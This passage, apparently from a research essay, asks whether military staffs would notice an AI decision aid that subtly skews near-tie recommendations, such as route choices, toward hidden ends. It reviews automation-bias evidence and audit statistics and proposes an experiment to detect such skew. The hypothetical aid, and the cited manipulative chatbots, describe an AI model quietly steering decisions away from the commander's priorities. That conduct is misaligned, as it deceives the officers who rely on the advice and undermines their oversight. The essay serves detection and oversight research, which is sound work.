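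Neither approach would reveal skewed advice by itself. A Navy crew that examines every recommendation carefully still examines them one at a time. To detect the skew, an organisation would have to assign someone to compare recommendations across units and months, and that person should not depend on the aid for their own work. If nobody has that job, each headquarters may assume that the developer is checking.

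An audit that finds nothing could also make officers less careful than the evidence justifies. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an aid has the 60% lean. Passing an audit of 153 near ties, with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, lowers that chance to about 0.2%, but passing an audit of 15 near ties lowers it only to 0.93%. Officers told only that the aid had passed an audit would not know how large the audit was and, like the cadets, might be swayed by any assurance of testing. Auditors could reduce this risk by reporting the smallest lean they would probably have caught.

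## Do the findings on ordinary errors carry over to skewed advice?

None of these experiments had officers spend months with an aid whose advice was mostly sound but skewed in one direction. Predictions about such officers therefore have to come from experiments on other kinds of bad advice. One could argue that people who overlook errors they could easily check will also miss a skew in advice that looks reasonable. Recent military samples, however, seem cautious or well calibrated, which is a reason for optimism. Catching a wrong instruction and noticing a skew may also be different abilities, in which case experiments on one would predict little about the other.

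### The pessimist's case

In Skitka's flight task, students followed about two thirds of the aid's wrong instructions, even though the gauges or the map plainly contradicted them. Catching such errors takes attention, knowledge and some suspicion. It takes all of that and more to catch a plausible error that no gauge contradicts, so people should catch plausible errors no more often than checkable ones.

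This claim is hard to dispute for single recommendations, but it assumes that the task and the person's vigilance stay the same, and that people detect bad advice one case at a time. Over months of work, an officer might notice that the advice is skewed without ever finding fault with any one recommendation.

Long exposure gives people more evidence about an adviser. Jones and colleagues cite earlier research in which people learned to discount a poor human adviser without any feedback, for instance when the adviser's guesses were much less accurate than their own. But a bias between nearly equal options is far less conspicuous, and long exposure also makes people less inclined to look for one. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College, cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI is often most dangerous when it is most reliable, because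 people pay more attention to a system that fails more often. So longer exposure probably helps only if someone keeps a record.

Suspicion of an adviser's motives could also make a difference. Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues (2014), in *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*, had 16 pairs of men play a betting game. The player saw the odds of a lottery, and an adviser with better information held up a card recommending a bet. The adviser earned a bonus if the player's final score fell within certain ranges, which were hidden from the player. The adviser therefore had reason to help until the score reached one of those ranges and then to mislead. Over 192 rounds, the players' choices best fitted a model in which they tracked both how good the advice was and how quickly the adviser's intentions were changing.

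These players knew from the start that the adviser had undisclosed incentives, and they saw the result of every round. Officers would probably start with a different doubt. In a survey by Kahn and colleagues, West Point cadets were more sceptical than the public that AI is more accurate than humans, but much less likely to call it "sinister". The researchers conclude that the cadets' scepticism is about what AI does in practice, not about malice. That scepticism is reasonable for most software, but it would not lead anyone to ask whose interests the advice serves.

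Officers also work in staffs, which is missing from the pessimist's case. Skitka's pairs of students made as many errors as people working alone, but they were a poor model of a staff because both students watched the same screen, only the pilot could press the buttons, and the co-pilot had up to 75 multiplication problems to do. Officers who handle different convoys have different evidence, which they can combine.

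### What happens when everyone uses the same model

Staffs often find errors because people who approached a problem differently disagree about it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that "algorithmic monoculture", or widespread reliance on the same models, removes the differences in thinking that let people recognise what those models miss. An article in Small Wars Journal similarly argues that a failure like the one behind a 2003 accident, which began with one battery's identification system, would today recur wherever the military ran the same AI model. The US military already shares AI tools widely. Its GenAI.mil platform has reached 1.5 million users, according to Nichols (2026) in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*.

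Suppose two cells of a brigade staff each ask an aid about the same 100 near ties. One cell's aid is sound and picks each road half the time, while the other's picks the networked road, road A, 60% of the time. If the aids choose independently, they will disagree about 50 times. The skewed aid will have picked road A in about 30 of those cases, and the sound aid in about 20. That imbalance is evidence of the lean, although the staff would need about 305 near ties to detect it reliably. If both cells use the same aid and it answers consistently, they will have no disagreements to investigate.

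Using models from different companies may help less than it seems. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. The high correlation partly reflects shared ignorance, because two models that gave every event a 40% chance would have perfectly correlated errors without favouring anything. But all three models also overestimated how often the answer would be yes, and comparing them would not have revealed this shared bias.

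In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people relied more on a panel of three AIs when all three agreed, much as matching verdicts had reassured people in the used-car experiment. A single dissenter partly relieved the pressure to conform, but did not necessarily make decisions more accurate. In Gor and colleagues' quiz tournament, AI advice misled initially correct teams 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when both AI teammates gave the same wrong answer. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* recommends treating unanimous agreement in ambiguous situations as a possible warning sign. This suits near ties well, because ten sound aids choosing independently between two equally good roads would all agree only about once in 500 cases.

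Two other studies suggest that a group can do worse when its members share a source, although neither is conclusive. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, had 17 people identify targets from a simulated drone while an AI marked each object as a target or not. The researchers then combined the answers into simulated teams. When a fast AI gave false cues, individuals were right 50.2% of the time and teams of eight 74.1%. With a slower AI, the figures were 61.1% and 100%. Baker and colleagues conclude that the fast AI's instant cues made people's errors correlated. But the two AIs also differed in accuracy, and people who are each right only half the time gain nothing from a simple majority vote, even if their errors are independent.

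The other study, *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), includes data on 1,894 human forecasters. Members of the same team, who saw one another's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as forecasters from different teams. Forecasters who shared only the same training had no extra errors in common. Team membership may not have been random, but the result suggests that an army can teach all its officers the same methods without making them err alike, and that giving them all the same source of information is riskier.

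In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that the common objections to monoculture fail and that the rest are not decisive. They write mainly about hiring, where the chief worry is that one algorithm could shut an applicant out of every job, so their conclusion doesn't directly apply to a military headquarters.

A better military reply is that a shared model makes a central audit much faster, provided that someone collects the logs, although it weakens the informal check that comes from disagreement. Suppose 100 brigades use the same aid, and each has a near tie on one day in three. In less than five days, they would together produce the 153 cases needed to detect a 60% lean. If each brigade had a different aid, each would need 15 months to produce that many.

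### The optimist's case

The best evidence for optimism is that West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as comparable members of the public. Michael Horowitz acknowledged to Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", but he takes the result as a sign that training could work.

Armed forces have unusual power to shape how people use machines. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that they could surpass the commercial sector at this because they control their users through testing, doctrine and rigorous training. Her example is the US Navy, which instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer handles it more safely. If the Navy can train pilots to do this, it can presumably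 train staff officers to check a recommendation. Skitka's experiment also showed that a short lesson can reduce commission errors.

This is a good case for training people to catch ordinary errors. Whether that training would help with skewed advice depends on what it changes. Skewed recommendations will still pass if officers learn to verify each one, but officers who learn to be more cautious in general may reduce the harm without detecting anything.

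Suppose an officer accepts 70% of an aid's recommendations, whatever they are, and otherwise picks a road by tossing a coin. In near ties, the skewed aid recommends road A 60% of the time. The share of those convoys that take road A is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50% = 57%

The officer has reduced the lean from 10 points to 7, but would also have rejected 30% of a sound aid's advice, so d′ is 0. If the officer always took the other road after rejecting a recommendation, the lean would shrink to 4 points, but the officer would still not have detected it.

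A smaller lean does less damage, but this way of reducing it has drawbacks. The officer would reject good advice on days when one road is clearly better. The lean would be harder to find in the brigade's convoy records, because detecting a 7-point lean takes about 313 near ties, compared with 153 for a 10-point lean. A lean of about 14 points in the advice would also restore the 10-point lean in the convoys.

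Low acceptance of AI advice in military samples, including the Israeli personnel's reluctance to approve AI-recommended strikes, is weak evidence that officers would notice skewed advice. Horowitz's case for training would be stronger if staffs learned to log decisions where the options were nearly tied, agree beforehand on what a sound record would look like, and compare the log with it. The cadet study does not test that skill.

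### The sceptic's case

Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as whether a vehicle belongs to the enemy, has a right answer, while a mystery, such as what the enemy intends, has no objectively correct solution. Pfaff points out that a failed plan may still have been the best one available, and that a successful plan may have rested on spurious correlations. Most experiments on automation bias use puzzles, but skewed advice affects choices that are closer to mysteries.

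To catch a wrong instruction, someone has to look at the right gauge and believe it, but to notice skewed advice, they have to remember or record many choices and know roughly what a sound aid would have chosen. An officer who caught every wrong instruction would have no advantage when two options are nearly tied, because neither recommendation would be wrong.

Some evidence suggests that people can have one of these abilities without the other. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who got no feedback resisted several false claims but trusted the adviser no less afterwards. Gor and colleagues found that a team's skill at answering quiz questions did not predict its skill at using AI. That comparison involved only a few teams and did not measure whether anyone noticed skewed advice, so it supports the sceptic only indirectly.

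The old experiments are probably more relevant than the sceptic allows. An officer who never looks at the alternative road will miss a washed-out bridge, and will also have no record that could reveal a skew in the advice. Heavy workload and reluctance to object should likewise reduce reports of both problems. The experiments may therefore predict when officers will miss skewed advice better than when they will notice it, because even officers who check may catch only the errors they can verify.

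### A direct test

A direct test would give working staffs one of three aids and follow them over many sessions. Kahn and colleagues have called for team experiments, but to study whether an organisation's procedures make its people trust AI too much. Suitable settings for such a test exist. Staff officers from a theatre army worked with language models in experiments at the US Army War College, according to an article in Military Strategy Magazine. In *The Machine Staff*, Richards and Arrington (2026) describe an AI system used to build courses of action at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025.

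Each staff could plan 30 convoys per session for 20 sessions, with ten near ties per session. If the aid leaned the same way in 60% of the 200 near ties, someone who counted perfectly would have about an 86% chance of detecting it. The researchers could score every route against written priorities from a fictional commander. The staff could judge the aid against the same priorities, a standard that real staffs often lack.

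The aid with random errors and the skewed aid should cause the same expected loss. Otherwise, staffs might object to one aid more often only because it did more harm. The point values below are hypothetical.

| Aid | Bad advice over 20 sessions | Average cost of each | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | None added | None | 0 |
| Random errors | 8 checkable errors, in no consistent direction | 5 points | 40 points |
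| Skewed | 20 near ties switched to the networked road | 2 points | 40 points |

The last two aids differ both in whether their errors favour one road and in whether staff can check those errors. A fourth aid could separate the effects of these differences by switching its advice in 20 near ties, ten towards each road, with the same total loss as the skewed aid. If staffs noticed the skewed aid but not this one, they would be responding to the direction of the errors.

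After each session, half of the staffs should learn how both roads would have scored. The others should learn only what happened to the convoys they sent, as they would in a real headquarters. Feedback greatly changed how people responded to an adviser that was always wrong, and this comparison would show whether it also helps when the advice is subtly skewed.

The researchers would need to measure three things separately. They would count overrides, split by whether the case was a near tie and which road the aid recommended. They would also record whether the staff report a pattern and can name its direction, and what cause they give for it. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbots, similarly measures whether people recognise manipulation separately from whether they go along with it.

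Asking people whether advice is skewed may prompt them to look for a skew, so the timing of the questions matters. Diaconescu and colleagues interrupted their game eight times to ask whether the adviser was helpful, misleading or uninformative. Here, it would be safer to record spontaneous reports during the sessions and save direct questions for the end. The researchers could first ask what the AI was trying to achieve, an open question that Smith and colleagues used, and then ask whether the aid favoured a particular road.

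To test how staffs attribute faults, the researchers would need to give them evidence about the cause beyond the recommendations, such as the aid's data coverage and network logs. After the staffs had given their own explanations, the researchers could add the comparison Fields proposed between accidental and deliberate faults.

After the final questions, every staff should do a short task with checkable errors. Their scores would show whether staffs that catch more ordinary errors are also better at noticing skewed advice. Putting this task last would keep it from making them more suspicious of the main aid.

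| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Staffs report a lean about as rarely with the skewed aid as with the sound one, and those that catch few checkable errors do worst | The pessimist |
| Staffs report the lean mainly when there is one, and override the networked road more often in near ties | The optimist |
| Staffs override all three aids about equally often and report no lean | General caution, without detection |
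| Success with checkable errors does not predict success in noticing the lean | The sceptic |

The optimist would also need to show that training causes the better results, by randomly assigning some staffs to receive it. The sceptic's view is compatible with either of the others, since staffs might be good or bad at noticing skewed advice for reasons unrelated to how well they catch ordinary errors.

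The main obstacle is the number of staffs the trial would need. If half of the staffs with a skewed aid reported a lean, compared with a tenth of those with a sound aid, the researchers would need about 20 staffs in each group to detect the difference reliably. Testing three aids, each with and without feedback, would take six groups, or about 120 staffs. A smaller trial could start with only the sound and skewed aids, but a finding of no difference would be inconclusive.

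### Deceiving the participants

The test works only if staffs don't know which aid they have. Researchers have handled similar problems in different ways. Jones and colleagues told participants on the consent form that the study required some deception and that they would receive a full explanation afterwards. Smith and colleagues revealed the AI's hidden aim, asked people to rate its advice again, and then explained the whole study. Baker and colleagues obtained approval from the UK Ministry of Defence's research ethics committee for an experiment with false AI cues, in which participants knew that the AI was imperfect.

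Researchers can also avoid lying to participants altogether. Diaconescu and colleagues told players truthfully that the adviser had incentives of his own. *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility* used a later version of the game, in which participants learned that bad advice could come either from the adviser's mistakes or from different incentives. In the direct test, researchers could tell every staff that some aids in the study give sound advice, some make mistakes, and some may favour ends other than the commander's.

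That warning would make the staffs more suspicious than officers normally are, which would change the result, but comparisons between the aids would still be fair because every group would hear it. If staffs failed to notice the lean even after the warning, unwarned officers would be unlikely to do better. If they did notice it, the researchers would still need to test whether officers notice it without a warning, perhaps with a second group that had consented to some information being withheld.

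Military participants need extra protection because an invitation from a superior can feel like an order. Someone outside their chain of command should recruit them, and their results should stay out of their personnel files. The experiment should also use a fictional aid and map, and be kept well away from real operations. Vicente and Matute's participants kept an AI's bias after the AI was switched off, so officers should not practise for weeks with skewed advice about roads they might one day use. They also should not leave distrusting sound systems in general. In the debriefing, researchers could go through the log with them and show which recommendations the skew had changed and how many had been sound.
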